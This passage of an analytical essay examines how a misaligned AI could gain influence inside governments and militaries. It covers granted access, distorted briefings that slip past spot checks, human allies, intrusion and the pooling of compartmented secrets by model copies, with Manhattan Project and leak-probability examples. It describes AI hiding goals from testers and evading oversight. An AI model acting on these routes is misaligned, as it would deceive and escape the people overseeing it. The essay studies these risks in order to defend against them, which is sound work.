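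More and more work is moving onto Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis tools. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) adds that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Using one system instead of several makes information easier to share, but it also increases the risk of common-cause failure, because a fault in Maven could now disrupt targeting, supplies and budgets together.

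The official plans go further. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven projects, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Enterprise Agents, is to develop AI agents for staff work. Another, Agent Network, is to develop them for battle management and for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also told the department's components to open up their data and wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a funding review.

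Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment and may have meant agreement among officials rather than the goals of an AI. Either way, he was telling commanders to accept more risk for speed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy neither mentions the ethical use of AI nor explicitly cancels the department's long-standing preference for meaningful human control of weapons. The strategy orders the department to build these agents, but the official who still had no AI in an email inbox in September suggests that such orders can take a while to change the tools staff use.

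Removing an AI that is already in use also takes time. Around the end of February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's models from national security systems. Michael told reporters in September that Maven had switched months earlier and that the switch was about 90% complete across the classified systems as a whole. He called relying on one model a mistake. The department replaced Anthropic's models with those of other companies, which reduced its dependence on a single supplier but not on AI.

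### Britain and NATO

Civilian governments have generally been more cautious. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside email and office software, for a three-month trial. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial separately and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Neither result suggests that the civil service couldn't function without AI, but Copilot does work on people's actual messages and files, which is the kind of access the Pentagon official wanted and didn't have.

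In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven to combine intelligence, targeting and planning in the command that runs its operations. It completed the purchase only six months after stating the requirement. NATO and the United States therefore depend on the same company for some of their military planning software.

### What stops when the systems fail

When a system fails, everyone has to try to work without it. Failures are therefore better evidence of what people could still do without the system than adoption figures, which are a poor guide.

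On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, with ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment. A review by the consultancy PwC (2021) found that the HSE switched off all its IT systems in response and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This removed the attackers' access, but doctors and nurses also immediately lost access to patient records. According to the technology news site The Stack, the HSE had more than 130,000 staff and 70,000 devices, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

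Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, according to a briefing on the attack by the US health department (HHS). Email and networked telephone lines were also down, so people coordinated by mobile phone, by fax and in person. They could keep treating many patients, though more slowly. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but full recovery took about four months. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that the HSE took 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70 for such incidents. The HSE detected the intruders faster than average, but they had still been in its systems for 57 days.

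The HSE was badly prepared, with nobody at senior level responsible for cybersecurity, so other institutions might recover faster. But it was lucky that the mobile networks its staff turned to belonged to other companies and still worked. An adversary able to attack those networks too would have left staff with little besides paper and meetings.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent out a faulty update. That was less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't receive a correction over the network, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The American airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Some airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and many British family doctors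 lost access to electronic records and used paper. Hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres had trouble on the same morning because they all used the same security software.

A digital failure can also disable the tools an institution needs to repair it. On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from each other and from the internet during routine maintenance. This disabled many of the internal tools they would normally have used to find and fix the fault. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down, and its services were unavailable for about six hours.

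People recovered from all three failures, so even heavy dependence need not be fatal. But in each case systems stopped working, which people notice at once and usually start working around within hours. If an AI quietly read or altered messages, nobody would have a reason to switch to paper. The closest parallel in these cases is the 57 days the attacker spent in the HSE's network before the HSE shut down its systems.

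### Which parts of a defence are most digital

A defence against a dangerous AI would need people to detect the threat, deliberate about it, give orders and inform the public. Detection depends most on digital systems. Staff can't see what a program is doing by looking at the machine it runs on, so they rely on logs and alarms that other software produces. Unlike prescribing in a hospital, network monitoring can't be done on paper. The few physical signs, such as a data centre's electricity use, reveal little about what the computers are working on.

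To warn millions of people within hours, a government needs broadcasters, telephone networks or websites, all of which run on computers. The CrowdStrike fault took the British channel Sky News off the air for part of the morning. Printed notices and loudspeaker vans still work, but they are slow and reach few people. People also have to believe the warning is genuine, and even the Army official's colleagues were unsure about a real message from their own department.

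Institutions need digital systems to send orders mainly when the orders must reach many organisations, for example to defend power grids or banks. The CrowdStrike repairs showed how slow work across many organisations becomes when technicians can't send a fix over the network.

Deliberation needs digital systems least, since a small group can meet in a room and leave its telephones outside. Heavy dependence matters most in how the group gets its information. An AI that drafts the briefing can influence the decision without being present at the meeting or breaking into any system. The group could avoid this by reading the original documents or having people summarise them, but that takes time, which may be short in an emergency, and staff who still know how to do the work.

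## How could an AI gain a foothold inside an institution?

Writers on AI risk describe three broad ways an AI could gain a foothold inside an institution. The institution can grant it access because it is useful, and an AI that drafts a committee's briefings already has a foothold of this kind. An AI can also break into computer systems, or work through people who have access themselves. Security staff are best prepared for break-ins, which violate rules and may leave traces. They may find no sign of a problem when the institution granted the access, because no rule was broken.

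### Access that an institution grants

An AI assistant has to read an official's email to answer it, so the institution gives the assistant an account, as it would a new employee. The security software treats whatever the assistant does with that account as ordinary work.

A misaligned AI assistant can infiltrate an institution even if the institution bought and installed it. The managers think it will serve the institution's goals, so their consent is not informed. A spy who gets a job by applying for it is in a similar position, with a genuine pass and password. Security services screen applicants to catch such spies. The nearest equivalent for an AI is an alignment test, which developers cannot yet carry out with confidence.

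An AI's access also tends to grow. An assistant that reads a calendar becomes more useful if it can book meetings, and then if it can answer invitations. Each extension saves time and adds little risk by itself, so an institution can end up granting a great deal of access without anyone deciding on the total. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to add pressure, with firms that insist on strict human oversight losing ground to firms that hand over more control. They see states under similar pressure from rival states.

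### Steering by records and messages

Staff in a bureaucracy act on records because they can't check everything themselves. A payroll clerk pays the people on the payroll because she doesn't have time to confirm in person that each of them works there. If somebody adds a name to the list, she will pay that person too. Whoever writes the records can therefore direct the work of people they have never met.

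In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes how Assyrian traders recorded loans on clay tablets some 4,000 years ago. A borrower who had repaid a loan still owed the money until somebody "killed" the tablet, for instance by breaking its seal. If the tablet was lost before then, the debt disappeared. But a tablet had no effect until a person read it. Harari argues that AI is different because a computer can read one record, make a decision and write the next record without a person being involved. An AI could therefore gain power as a bureaucrat, by deciding who gets a loan or a job, without resembling the robots in films.

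Harari uses the Roman emperor Tiberius to show how much power someone can gain by controlling a ruler's information. Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. For several years Sejanus had much of an emperor's power without the title. Harari suggests that an AI could gain the same hold over a dictator who relied on it for warnings of plots, since the dictator would have no independent way to tell true warnings from false ones. This kind of control is much weaker when the ruler has another source of information. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Sejanus fell after the emperor's sister-in-law had a trusted slave carry a letter to Capri revealing his plans.

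An AI could steer its readers just by choosing which true information to show them. If it condenses 400 field reports a day into one page for a minister, perhaps ten of them will fit, and a different ten could give the minister a different picture of the country. Private secretaries have always had this power, but each secretary has it in only one office, while copies of the same AI could have it in every office.

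Spot checks help, but they are more likely to catch repeated distortions than a single one. If staff check a random one in twenty memos against their sources and notice every distortion in the memos they check, one distorted memo has a 95% chance of getting through, and ten have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of all getting through. An institution would therefore be safer checking every memo behind the few decisions it could not reverse.

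People also correct false records when events contradict them. If a stock list shows a full warehouse, a driver who finds it empty will complain. Such corrections come quickly for deliveries and payments, but slowly or never for advice about risks that may not materialise. Much of the advice a government would need about whether an AI is safe concerns such risks. The Pentagon teams that now use AI to draft their reports to Congress are open to this sort of steering, but that is not evidence that any model has steered them.

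### The check that human staff provide

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that a leader who could replace these people with AI systems would no longer need their consent. The systems might be openly loyal to that leader, or somebody might have given them a secret loyalty that testers failed to detect. Forethought also worries that a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup.

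Forethought is mainly concerned with human plotters, but losing this check would help a misaligned AI just as much. Suppose a scheme needs 20 officials to go along with it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 20 copies of one model do these jobs instead, they will probably all behave alike, a common-cause failure that lowers the chance of any objection towards 10%.

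Real officials aren't independent either, since they watch each other and fear the same superiors, so the loss would be smaller. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders 99% of the time could even be a better check, because it would be more dependable than most civil services. Forethought recommends such training, and advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that a hidden fault in one does not affect the others. It also points out that a human plotter could take power using AI systems that only seemed obedient, and then lose it to them.

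These dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its study. The dangers that involve loyalty also depend on institutions putting AI into important roles, as the Pentagon plans to do with agents in battle management.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI plotting to take it. In their view, states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The people who apply the law also moderate what the state does by using their own judgement. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and if AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax, the same could become true of every state. Each step might look sensible, because services would improve and costs would fall, and governments that held back would risk falling behind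 their rivals. Containment and secrecy offer no protection against this, because it can happen without any AI trying to escape or uncover secrets.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI will replace people in nearly all kinds of work. Earlier machines did not, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to harder ones, whereas AI may do the harder ones too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, identifies a further assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption could be false if, for example, the upheaval damaged the economies that pay for the chips and data centres.

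Even a partial version of this process would weaken later defences. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, so people who can do the work without AI may become scarce before AI can fully replace them.

### Many copies and human allies

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a huge population of AIs plotting together, though he leaves the question of why they would want to for other posts. He compares them to rebels before a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. The AIs would also mostly behave well while they waited, so firms would go on deploying more of them.

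To be safe from shutdown, the AIs would need their own servers or a way to hide on other people's. Karnofsky thinks they could get these through important systems they might already operate for work, through security holes in their employers' servers, or through human allies, who can do things a program can't, such as own property. He suggests that AIs could win allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or sincerely promising to treat them well afterwards.

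An AI may not need much skill to gain influence through people. An official who is short of staff has good reasons to give an assistant more access, and a politician may want an AI that obeys without question. Neither needs persuading, so the experiments in which AI proved more persuasive than elite debaters are more relevant to people who have a reason to refuse.

One objection is that different companies' AIs would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs is no help if they all have different goals from humans and are willing to work together. That is true, but whether they would work together is the point in dispute. Copies of one model might well share a goal, but models that different companies have trained for different purposes have less reason to, and any one of them could report the plot. A conspiracy across many models, like one among the 20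 officials, has many potential informers, while a conspiracy among copies of a single model has in effect only one. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore most plausible where institutions rely on a single model.

### The evidence on intrusion

Of the three routes, intrusion has the clearest public record. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude coding tool. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group working for the Chinese state had used the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

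The method spread within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated was using it, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They may also understate what AI can do, because the company found no attackers using its strongest models for intrusion. Above all, they provide evidence about AI's skill but little about its motives, because people wanted the stolen data and made the important decisions. A misaligned AI would need its own reason to attack and would have to make those decisions well by itself.

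Intruders also need a way in, and researchers are finding more software flaws than ever. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of these flaws had been there all along, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become twice as bad in a year. Each repair also leaves one fewer flaw for attackers to use.

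Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time (down from 1.9% a year earlier). Flaws found by AI were no more likely to be exploited than the rest (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%).

If about half of the flaws recorded in 2025 appeared in the first six months, 1.9% of that half is roughly 460. The number of flaws that attackers used therefore seems to have risen slightly, and the percentage fell only because the total grew much faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers, who use a narrower count, found a clearer rise, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

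These figures include only detected attacks. The intruders in Ireland's health network revealed themselves with ransomware, but an intruder who stayed hidden might never appear in the statistics. An attacker also may need only one unrepaired flaw. If an institution's software had 1,000 of the recorded flaws and attackers were using 1.4% of them, they would have 14 to try. After getting in, an attacker would still have much to do before reaching a particular plan.

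Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. The company also reports flaws to open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes to the list.

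Most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, so the ratio of 217 to 37,966 makes maintainers look slower than they are. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a figure of 4,866 reported but unrepaired flaws, which means maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they had received. By the end of November, the figures were 629 repairs out of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Either repairs had sped up or Anthropic had confirmed older repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

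Human review is the bottleneck both before and after potential flaws are reported. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Maintainers then have to judge the reports they receive. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

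### How AI helps defenders

Finding flaws in software is as useful to its owners as to attackers. Anthropic reports that AI models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Owners can search their code before they release it, and they can install a repair without hiding it. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects and, by its own account, has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its investigators also used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

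Whether attackers or defenders gain more seems to depend on how quickly institutions install security updates. Google researchers quoted by Greig think attacks have risen mainly because attackers are exploiting high-risk flaws faster, rather than because there are many more previously unknown flaws. If a hospital takes two months to install an update, having an AI find the flaw early will not make it much safer.

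Defending with AI also creates a risk, because an AI that searches for flaws or watches for intruders needs access to the institution's code and activity logs. Closing the second route this way therefore widens the first. This is usually a good trade against human criminals, but against a misaligned AI it depends on whether the defending AI is trustworthy. Karnofsky's scenario includes AIs that coordinate with the ones people use for protection.

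### Does intelligence convert into power?

Critics of these scenarios argue that intelligence does not automatically bring power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that we should worry about it rather than intelligence. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and to demand proof of reliability in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They also doubt that AI, however intelligent it becomes, can greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that did gain a foothold would still face audits, monitoring and people with their own AI tools.

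Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across almost all cognitive tasks. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls it an illusion that distracts from the real problems of governing digital technology in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. One error he sees in the idea is the belief that superior calculation would give a machine control over physical resources and social institutions.

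Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions that an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as its supply of chips or the companies that own the infrastructure. Many defined the danger in terms of consciousness or self-awareness without showing how a machine would acquire either.

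This criticism of those papers seems fair, but it applies less well to the arguments above. The reviewers searched in September 2024, before Forethought or Kulveit and colleagues published their arguments, and excluded blogs and books, where they acknowledge most of this debate takes place. Kulveit and colleagues write almost entirely about economic and institutional conditions. None of the three routes requires consciousness either, since a program that selects the wrong ten reports for the minister has the same effect whether or not it is aware of anything.

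The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI doesn't have to convert its intelligence into power if an institution has already given it some power by granting it access. They could agree with this, since their main advice is that people should be careful about how much power they give AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether institutions will follow that advice. The Pentagon's preference for speed is some evidence that they won't, even in high-stakes work. But a Pentagon official still couldn't connect an AI to an email inbox, which is evidence for the slower adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

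Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that AI first prove itself in minor tasks would catch incompetent systems and probably careless ones, but it would not reliably catch the AI that Bostrom and Karnofsky describe, which behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for before and after release. Their doubts about AI's ability to persuade people now look weaker, because an AI has outdone professional fundraisers, though only for small sums.

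Karnofsky's argument depends more on the number of AI copies than on their brilliance, so the fact that the cleverest people seldom run countries does little to weaken it. Copies of one AI could work in thousands of offices at once, which no person could do. The numbers are the least speculative part of the argument, since companies already run many copies of each model. The claim that those copies would adopt their own goals, hide them from testers and coordinate across institutions is an extrapolation. Current systems do most of the labour in some intrusions and write documents that officials act on, but people set the aims in both cases. An institution could gauge its current exposure by counting how many of last month's important decisions rested on text that no person had compared with its sources.

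## Do compartments stop a capable agent from seeing the whole plan?

Institutions divide their secrets into compartments so that no single employee or intruder can learn enough to do serious harm. An AI that drafts memos in one office learns what that office knows, which may be very little. If compartments also work against AI, an AI with access to one part of an institution might not learn the institution's plan for controlling AI, but compartments were designed with human spies in mind.

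### What compartments protect against

Classification levels sort information by the harm its disclosure could do. In the United States, officials mark a document confidential if its release could damage national security, secret if the damage could be serious, and top secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Staff must pass a background check to get a clearance for each level, but this doesn't protect against someone who passes and later turns out to be careless or disloyal.

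Need-to-know limits the damage a spy with a clearance can do. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, published by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how the project that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War applied this principle. Employees could have only the classified information their jobs required, so a clearance was not enough on its own. A cleared chemist who was a spy would have been able to betray the chemistry he worked on, but not the design of the bomb.

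Separated duties protect the integrity of a plan by limiting what each person can do, whereas levels and need-to-know protect its confidentiality. In a well-run accounts department, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also approve the payment, so stealing takes two dishonest people. Multi-party authorisation applies the same idea to a single action by requiring more than one person to approve it.

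### One model in many compartments

Compartments rely partly on the limits of human spies, who usually work in one place, read slowly and get tired. Copies of one AI model can work in every office that uses it without getting tired.

Fragments can reveal more together than separately, so it matters whether an adversary gets bored of comparing them. Suppose an institution has 1,000 documents, and some pair of them reveals a plan that neither reveals alone. There are 499,500 possible pairs. A person who spent a minute on each would need about four working years to check them all, and few institutions have an adversary willing to do that. A thousand copies of an AI working at the same pace would finish in a little over eight hours.

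To see the whole plan, the copies would first need access to the documents, and running the same model on both sides of a barrier doesn't automatically provide it. Copies share what the model learned in training, but not what each one reads afterwards. The copy in the budget office has no information about this morning's work in the targeting office unless something carries it across, such as a shared memory, a common store of activity logs, or a later round of training on documents from both offices. Institutions often build such links on purpose because they make the AI more useful.

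Need-to-know restrictions can still work when the same model is on both sides of a barrier, as long as nothing connects the copies. Separation of duties is more vulnerable, because copies tend to behave alike even without exchanging information. If one copy prepares a payment and another approves it, the approval adds little protection.

### Why leaks add up and layers multiply

Suppose 100 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63%, and it rises with each additional person who knows. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts has the same chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

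Each barrier added to a layered defence helps, because an adversary has to get through all of them. If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Compartments make it less likely that the whole plan will leak. Suppose the 100 people form ten groups of ten, and each group knows one-tenth of the plan. The chance that something leaks is still 63%, but an adversary who needs the whole plan now needs a leak from every group. The chance that any one group leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all ten leak is less than one in ten billion. Real leaks are never that independent, but the difference is large enough to explain why governments put up with the inconvenience of compartments.

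Common-cause failure can remove most of this benefit. In the example with three layers, suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. This cause occurs 1% of the time. Each layer also fails separately 9% of the time, so all three do so at once about 0.07% of the time (0.09³). The total chance that all three fail is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 1.0%, so the institution would do much better to work on the shared cause.

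An AI model that serves a whole institution is a shared cause of this kind. Suppose all ten groups use the same assistant, and there is a 1% chance that it is misaligned and can pool what its copies read. However discreet the people are, the chance of losing the whole plan is then at least 1%, about a hundred million times higher than before. Nobody knows the true probability, but it would have to be extraordinarily small for the compartments to protect the plan as well as before. A security hole in the assistant or a faulty update from its supplier would also reach all ten groups.

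Forethought's remedy for shared faults is to buy from several suppliers, and the Pentagon has begun to do this on GenAI.mil. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join Google's Gemini there later that month. Vincent reports that officials did not announce the addition of Grok and ChatGPT until 31 August. But having several models can make secrets less safe, because if staff in every compartment can use any of three models, each of the three could leak the whole plan. Giving each compartment its own model would be better for secrecy.

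### How long can a group keep a secret?

The 1% chance of a leak in these examples is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure, mainly to show that a secret as large as a faked moon landing would have come out by now. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, he puts the chance of exposure within t years at

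L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)).

The expression 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes uses this chance as the average number of leaks per year. To estimate p, he took three secrets that had been exposed and assumed that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The secrets were the US internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence.

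| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensic evidence | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a group that wants to keep the chance of exposure below 5% can have about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, 1,257 for ten years and 251 for fifty. The limit is about 12,500 divided by the number of years, so doubling the time halves the number of people. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit falls to about 42 people.

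Grimes's critics object mostly to the numbers he put into the formula. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) notes that the 30,000 people Grimes counted for PRISM were the entire workforce of the National Security Agency, most of whom may never have heard of the programme. If only 300 people knew, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes had chosen large numbers to be generous to the conspirators. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which makes leaks seem more common than they are. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three secrets came out through a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, exposed fraud in the FBI laboratory that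 he had taken no part in.

Grimes also made a calculus mistake, so the chance that some secrets had been exposed seemed to fall as the people who knew them died. Readers were disputing the equations within days, as PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) show. He fixed the mistake that March in a *Correction* (2016), and the mistake hadn't affected the results for groups of constant size. The formula still never allows an average of more than one leak a year, so even a secret that everyone on Earth knew would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This limit makes little difference for small groups.

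The formula is still useful for comparing plans for controlling an AI. If a dozen people plan a shutdown and carry it out within a week, the chance of exposure is less than one in 10,000 even at the FBI rate. If 1,000 staff have to know a standing procedure for ten years, the chance is 4% at the lowest rate and 89% at the highest. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, observes that many secrets need to last only until a plan has succeeded, and an emergency shutdown is a good example. But Grimes counts only exposure from inside the group, so the formula leaves out the added risk that an AI reads the group's files.

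### What happened in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is a demanding test of compartments, because it employed tens of thousands of people and historians now know a good deal about what leaked. Employees wore badges showing their clearance, according to the Nuclear Museum, and most construction workers had low clearance. The Army divided factory blueprints so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole. It required suppliers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. Even the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange only information that would help both, and only through named people.

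These measures seem to have worked against Germany and Japan. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Energy Department, reports that German physicists heard rumours of an Allied bomb but that no German or Japanese spy got inside the project. The project's security staff did handle more than 1,500 smaller leaks, most of them apparently accidental, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). When several clergymen in the American South preached in 1943 about the devastating energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Most employees knew too little to have given away much.

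The Soviet Union did much better. American agents caught its sources in the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, though only after some information had got out. They missed those at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and an Army machinist, David Greenglass. Like most Soviet sources in the project, these men acted out of political conviction rather than for money.

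Fuchs worked in the division that dealt with the theory of the bomb. Somebody has to know most of a plan to fit its parts together, so compartments offer little protection if that person is disloyal. Compartments also didn't stop Soviet intelligence from combining reports from different sources. None of the three spies at Los Alamos knew that the others were spying, but Hall's material confirmed and added to what Fuchs had sent. A misaligned AI with copies in several offices could likewise combine what each copy learned, and it wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

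The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was nearly identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. OSTI estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The Manhattan Project's managers did not know how much information they were losing. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 that credited prompt action with preventing any substantial loss of information. An institution's confidence in its compartments is therefore weak evidence that they work, especially against an adversary that wants to stay hidden.

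The compartments also slowed the project. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that scientists could have realised eighteen months earlier that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. They had failed to put two and two together, he said, "because the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was one of the system's fiercest critics, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was right, compartments delayed the Americans by about as much time as espionage saved the Soviet Union. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back".

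### Why institutions are opening their compartments

The best-known modern example of the harm compartments can do is the failure to share intelligence before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA learned in early 2000 that a man with links to al-Qaeda had flown to Los Angeles and that an associate of his had an American visa. It did not put them on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped to hijack an aircraft. That summer, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned about extremists at American flying schools, and agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the warning arrested a suspicious flying student. The official commission on the attacks concluded that agencies had to move from a need-to-know culture towards one of sharing.

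Sharing information also has risks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She could reach them from her desk partly because the government had made them more widely available after 2001. An AI with the same access could have read them all much faster than she could.

Since 2025 the US government has again been opening its compartments. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), signed on 20 March, tells agencies to give designated officials prompt access to all their unclassified records and to remove internal rules that prevent sharing. It also requires access to data from every state programme that receives federal money. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), says the aim is to stop waste, fraud and abuse. This benefit is plausible, since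 some frauds are visible only to someone who can compare two agencies' records. POGO, a group that monitors the government, objects that the order goes against good practice in data security. The order doesn't open classified records, though it did give agencies 45 days to report on whether they were classifying too much.

The Pentagon's orders of January 2026 go further, because they cover data at every classification level. In that month's Department of War strategy, Hegseth required each part of the department to list its data and how to get access to it. The department's digital and AI office can order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses one of its requests has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. This shifts the burden of justification from the people who want information, who had to show a need for it under the Manhattan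 Project's rules, to the people who hold it. Requiring a clearance and a valid purpose preserves some need-to-know, but data holders are under pressure to grant access.

Hegseth's reason was that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate systems, unseen by the people who could use it. He called data hoarding a risk to national security, Lopez reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a companion memo turns part of the department's existing analytics system into a War Data Platform, which is meant to give AI agents and other programs standardised access to data across the department. The platform would give separate copies of a model a link between compartments that they otherwise lack. How much each agent can see will depend on the permissions administrators set. If an agent works with its user's permissions, it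 can see anything the department releases to that user.

### When AI manages the secrets

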